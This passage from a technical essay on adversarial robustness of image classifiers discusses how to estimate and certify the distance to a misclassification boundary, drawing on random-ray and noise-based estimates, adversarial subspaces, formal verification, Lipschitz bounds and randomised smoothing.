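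Distances along random rays can be inverted in the same way. In 3,072 dimensions, the median distance to a flat boundary, searching both ways along each line, is 82R, so a median of 8.2 implies R = 0.1. Using every distance is more precise. The squared alignments (R/g)² average 1/d, so N random lines give

R ≈ √(N/d) / √(1/g₁² + 1/g₂² + … + 1/g_N²).

For a complete set of d perpendicular lines, this becomes the exact formula from the section on axes. With a thousand random lines, the typical error is about 2%, compared with 4% for the median.

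Ford and colleagues tested the flat-boundary formula on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. For each test image, they found the noise level that caused a 1% error rate and compared it with the distance to the nearest error PGD could find. For most images, the distance was close to the formula's prediction. An adversarially trained network deviated most, with errors farther away than predicted. The search stopped at a distance of 1, so it could not measure larger distances.

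Training with Gaussian noise increased both the tolerated noise level and the distance to the nearest error. *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers* reports that training with random noise did little to reduce susceptibility to attack on CIFAR-10 and lowered accuracy a lot. These findings are compatible because that paper counts an image as susceptible if the attack works at any distance up to 5, so the boundary can move much further from an image without changing whether it counts.

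Some theory supports assuming a flat boundary. In *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri prove that ReLU networks of fixed depth with random weights are almost linear in a large ball around any given input, if the layers are wide enough. A step along the gradient then changes the sign of the output at a distance of order ‖x‖/√d. But random rays cross such a boundary at distances of order ‖x‖, and the ball in the proof is smaller than that by a large logarithmic factor. The theorem therefore covers the closest adversarial example but not the crossings needed to estimate R. It also leaves open whether networks stay nearly linear after training.

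The distance estimated from noise applies only to the boundary that the noise crosses. In an example from Ford and colleagues, an ImageNet network labelled 0.1% of noisy copies of a panda photograph "miniature poodle" at σ = 0.08. This rate predicts a distance of 0.246 to the "miniature poodle" boundary, and an attack aimed at that label found the boundary at 0.189. An attack that accepted any wrong label reached "indri" at 0.024, about a tenth of the predicted distance.

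Both estimates fail for the misclassified ball. Any noisy copy inside the ball lies on a ray that hits it, so at every noise level the error rate is at most the fraction of rays that hit the ball, which is below 2 × 10⁻²⁸. Assuming a flat boundary, a million copies without an error would suggest that R is at least 0.45 at σ = 0.1 and at least 2.3 at σ = 0.5, although R is 0.1 in both cases. Random rays would give an infinite estimate because none of them would cross a boundary. If there were also a flat boundary 20R away, both methods could measure the distance to it accurately, but they would overestimate R by a factor of 20.

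The estimates can also be too small. If x is inside a ball of radius 50R that contains all the correctly labelled points, most random rays cross its surface at about 10R, and dividing the median distance by 82 gives about 0.11R. An estimate based on a flat boundary is therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound on the distance to the boundary, whereas a crossing that the search has found gives an upper bound.

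Ford and colleagues prove a bound that holds for boundaries of any shape. If a share μ of the noisy copies is misclassified, with μ below one half, then the median distance from a noisy copy to its nearest error is at most −σ·Φ⁻¹(μ). This follows from the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which implies that among all misclassified regions with the same μ, a half-space has the largest median distance from the noisy copies. The bound applies only to the noisy copies and does not limit R for the original image.

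### Are the missed examples isolated?

Random rays can miss a large region. If the ball has a radius of 5 and lies R = 0.01 from x, it is 1,000 times as wide as its distance from x. Even in the ball of radius 50R, almost every adversarial example is surrounded by other points of the ball. To find out what such regions look like in trained networks, Paiton and colleagues started from the closest adversarial examples they could find.

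For each of 100 CIFAR-10 test images, the paper uses the network's gradients to search for the shortest perturbation that changes the label. It then searches for the shortest one perpendicular to the first, the shortest one perpendicular to both, and so on, up to 50 directions. All pixel values must stay within their allowed range. Because each search is approximate, the distances are upper bounds. The table shows how many of the 100 images had a wrong label within a given Euclidean distance along the first and the tenth direction, calculated from the paper's accuracies.

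| Distance | Ordinary, 1st direction | Ordinary, 10th | Adversarially trained, 1st | Adversarially trained, 10th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 46 | 12 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 98 | 89 | 12 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 100 | 28 | 4 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 60 | 19 |
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 97 | 81 |

In the ordinary network, the boundary was nearly as close along the tenth direction as along the first. A single flat boundary could not produce this. The squared alignments of ten perpendicular directions with n sum to at most 1, so at least one of the ten meets the boundary at a distance of at least √10·R, about 3.2R. But for at least 43 images, the first distance was above 0.1 and the tenth was at most 0.25, a ratio below 2.5. If the first distance is close to R, then either the boundary wraps around these images in some directions, or several other classes are nearby.

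The boundary could be close along each of ten perpendicular directions but far away between them. Paiton and colleagues checked this by searching along 100 random rays in each subspace spanned by the directions found so far. The average distance to the boundary grew smoothly and more slowly than the number of dimensions, with most of the growth in the first few. For one image, the mean distance in the 50-dimensional subspace was 0.093, which is less than half a brightness level per value. In a minority of cases, the boundary was much further away between the directions than along them.

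Paiton and colleagues call these close-boundary subspaces adversarial subspaces, and argue that they contradict older explanations that adversarial examples are isolated points or lie on sharp protrusions of the boundary. The measurements support this for the examples their attack found. They provide little evidence about the rest of the space, because 50 dimensions are only 1.6% of 3,072. An attack that uses gradients to search for the nearest errors could also overlook an isolated error.

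Paiton and colleagues sampled random rays within the subspaces and dropped every crossing outside the pixel box, which left at least 40% of the rays for the ordinary network and at least 60% for the adversarially trained one. The reported distances therefore describe only the directions in which the boundary was close enough to reach with a valid image. Half of all rays never cross a flat boundary, so keeping 40% is compatible with a boundary that is close on one side and far away on the other. The problem was worse on MNIST, where most pixels are at the edge of their range and 90% of the crossings in six-dimensional subspaces around images were outside the box for the ordinary network.

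Clipping would have kept more rays but bent them. Paiton and colleagues applied He and colleagues' clipping method to 100 MNIST images and found that no two directions remained exactly perpendicular. A set of 784 clipped directions is therefore no longer guaranteed to include one with an alignment of at least 1/28.

Adversarial training moved the decision boundary farther from the inputs along every measured direction, with a larger shift along the tenth than the first. It also made the distances within a subspace more uniform. People could see the perturbations from about the twentieth direction onward, whereas those for the ordinary network were still hard to see at the fiftieth. Networks with a different architecture showed much the same pattern, so the training method mattered more than the architecture.

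Even a large adversarial subspace is hard to find with random rays. A random unit vector in 3,072 dimensions typically has a component of length about 0.128 in a given 50-dimensional subspace. Suppose the boundary is at distance r in every direction within the subspace, and moving perpendicular to the subspace never changes the label. A random ray would then cross the boundary at a distance of about 7.8r. This case favours detection because the region with the wrong label extends indefinitely in the other 3,022 dimensions. If the region is bounded in those dimensions, as in the ball, the ray may miss it.

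### How far one can turn from an attack

Rossolini (2026), in *How Worst-Case Are Adversarial Attacks?*, tests how much a successful attack direction v can change before the label becomes correct again. The method draws a random vector with mean κv and standard deviation 1 in each coordinate, rescales it to the attack's length, and queries the model with the result. The direction is uniformly random at κ = 0 and approaches v as κ grows. Its cosine similarity with v is about κ/√(κ² + d), where d is the input dimension.

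The test measured the κ at which an average of 25% of the random perturbations changed the label, using a ResNet-50 on ImageNet and perturbations of Euclidean length 1. This κ was 68 for PGD with 20 steps, 39 for an attack that takes a single gradient step, and 31 for Rossolini's attack, which averages gradients over noisy perturbations to find broader regions.

The angular neighbourhoods that PGD exploits are wide in terms of angle, although Rossolini concludes that they are extremely narrow. With 150,528 dimensions, κ = 68 means an alignment of 0.17, so a typical perturbation is 80° from the attack direction, and for κ = 31 the angle is 85°. Random noise rarely enters these neighbourhoods because about 95% of random directions are within 0.3° of perpendicular to v. The width also depends on how far the attack goes beyond the boundary. If the boundary is flat and the attack goes 10R in the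 best direction, any direction with an alignment above 0.1 also succeeds at that length.

For the ball at κ = 11, random perturbations of length 10R have an average alignment of 0.197 with the direction of the centre, and about half of them land in the ball. A search given the direction to within 79° therefore succeeds about half the time, while a search without this information needs more than 10²⁷ rays.

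Rossolini also searched for errors with up to 700,000 random perturbations per image. This found errors on far fewer images than the attacks did, except at large perturbation sizes. When noise close to uniform did change the label, the network's confidence on the original image had usually been low, so low confidence may indicate which images are at risk from noise. High confidence did not indicate that an image was safe from attacks.

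Olivier and Raj (2022), in *How Many Perturbations Break This Model?*, propose adversarial sparsity, a related measure of how hard it is to find a successful perturbation when its direction is restricted. It can distinguish a defence that has no effect from one that makes successful perturbations rarer without eliminating them. They found that data augmentation alone can increase robustness by this measure, even when accuracy under attack stays the same. This helps against an attacker limited to a few directions, but R may not have changed.

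### What a lower bound on R requires

A lower bound on R also has to cover the rays that no search has tried. *Towards Certifying the Asymmetric Robustness for Neural Networks* (Li, Ji and colleagues) divides the methods for certifying such a bound into two kinds. Complete methods can certify every safe region, but they take a lot of computation. Incomplete methods scale to larger networks but sometimes fail to certify a safe region.

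Formal verification uses the network's weights to prove that no input in a given region has a wrong label. For a ReLU network, a complete method has to account for every on/off combination of units that can occur in the region. A single ray usually crosses only thousands of linear pieces, but in a ball, 1,000 undecided units (units that could be either on or off) allow up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations. Good methods rule out most of these without checking them individually, but the problem is NP-complete, so complete verification is limited to networks and regions with few undecided units.

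Incomplete verification replaces exact values with ranges. Li and colleagues start with a range for each input coordinate and calculate a range for every unit, layer by layer. This is fast, but it ignores how units depend on each other. If two inputs vary between −0.1 and 0.1, and two units each compute the sum of the inputs, each unit's range is −0.2 to 0.2. If the next layer subtracts one unit from the other, the result is always 0, but the calculated range is −0.4 to 0.4. Such errors can accumulate over many layers until the certified region is too small to be useful.

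Li and colleagues' method can certify a region that extends further in one direction than the other along each axis. If a single input has the value 0.3 and the label changes above 0.5, a symmetric method can certify only the interval from 0.1 to 0.5, while theirs can extend it down to 0. The resulting box also covers all combinations of changes within it, which a set of distances along the axes does not.

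A Lipschitz bound limits how quickly the scores can change, so the correct label's lead at x gives a lower bound on R, as in the first section. Multiplying together the largest factor by which each layer can stretch a vector gives a valid Lipschitz bound, but often a very loose one. Ten layers that each stretch by at most a factor of 2 give a bound of 1,024 for the whole network, so a lead of 2 certifies a distance of only about 0.001. If the designer limits every layer to a factor of 1, the same lead certifies a distance of 1.41.

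That restriction can make it harder to fit the data. Bartlett and colleagues cite a proof that networks with only slightly more parameters than they need to fit random data have large Lipschitz constants. This doesn't rule out useful bounds on real images, but Rossolini lists computational demands and scalability as obstacles to obtaining robust networks.

Randomised smoothing replaces the classifier with a vote. It adds Gaussian noise to many copies of x, labels each one with f, and returns the most common label. If the correct label has a share p of the vote, with p above one half, the result cannot change within a Euclidean distance of

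σ · Φ⁻¹(p).

This guarantee uses Ford and colleagues' flat-boundary formula. Among misclassified regions that contain the same share of the noise around x, a half-space gains votes fastest as x moves towards it. A half-space wins half the votes only once x has moved a distance of σ·Φ⁻¹(p), so no other region can do so sooner. The guarantee holds for any f and requires only its labels.

One has to estimate p from samples, so the certificate holds only with high probability. If f labels all 100,000 noisy copies correctly, the certified distance is 3.8σ at 99.9% confidence, or 0.95 for σ = 0.25. Ten times as many copies would raise it only to 4.35σ. More noise extends the distance only while f still labels most noisy copies correctly.

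The reach is much shorter in the ℓ∞ norm. A Euclidean ball of radius 0.95 guarantees that every coordinate can change by up to 0.95/√d at once. For a 32 × 32 colour image, this limit is 4.4 brightness levels, but for a 224 × 224 image it is only 0.6, less than the smallest change an 8-bit image can store.

*How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers* objects that certification with random noise would need exponentially many samples to find even one misclassified copy. This is true near a flat boundary when the noise has a fixed length, but smoothing fixes σ instead, so the error rate is the same in any dimension. Smoothing also doesn't need to find errors, since its certificate is strongest when every copy is classified correctly.

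The objection does apply if one reads the certificate as describing the original classifier f. With σ = R, noise in 3,072 dimensions is about 55R long, so even at the centre of the misclassified ball, almost every noisy copy lands outside it. The vote therefore returns the correct label throughout the ball, and smoothing can certify a radius of 3.8R around x even though f has an adversarial example at distance R.
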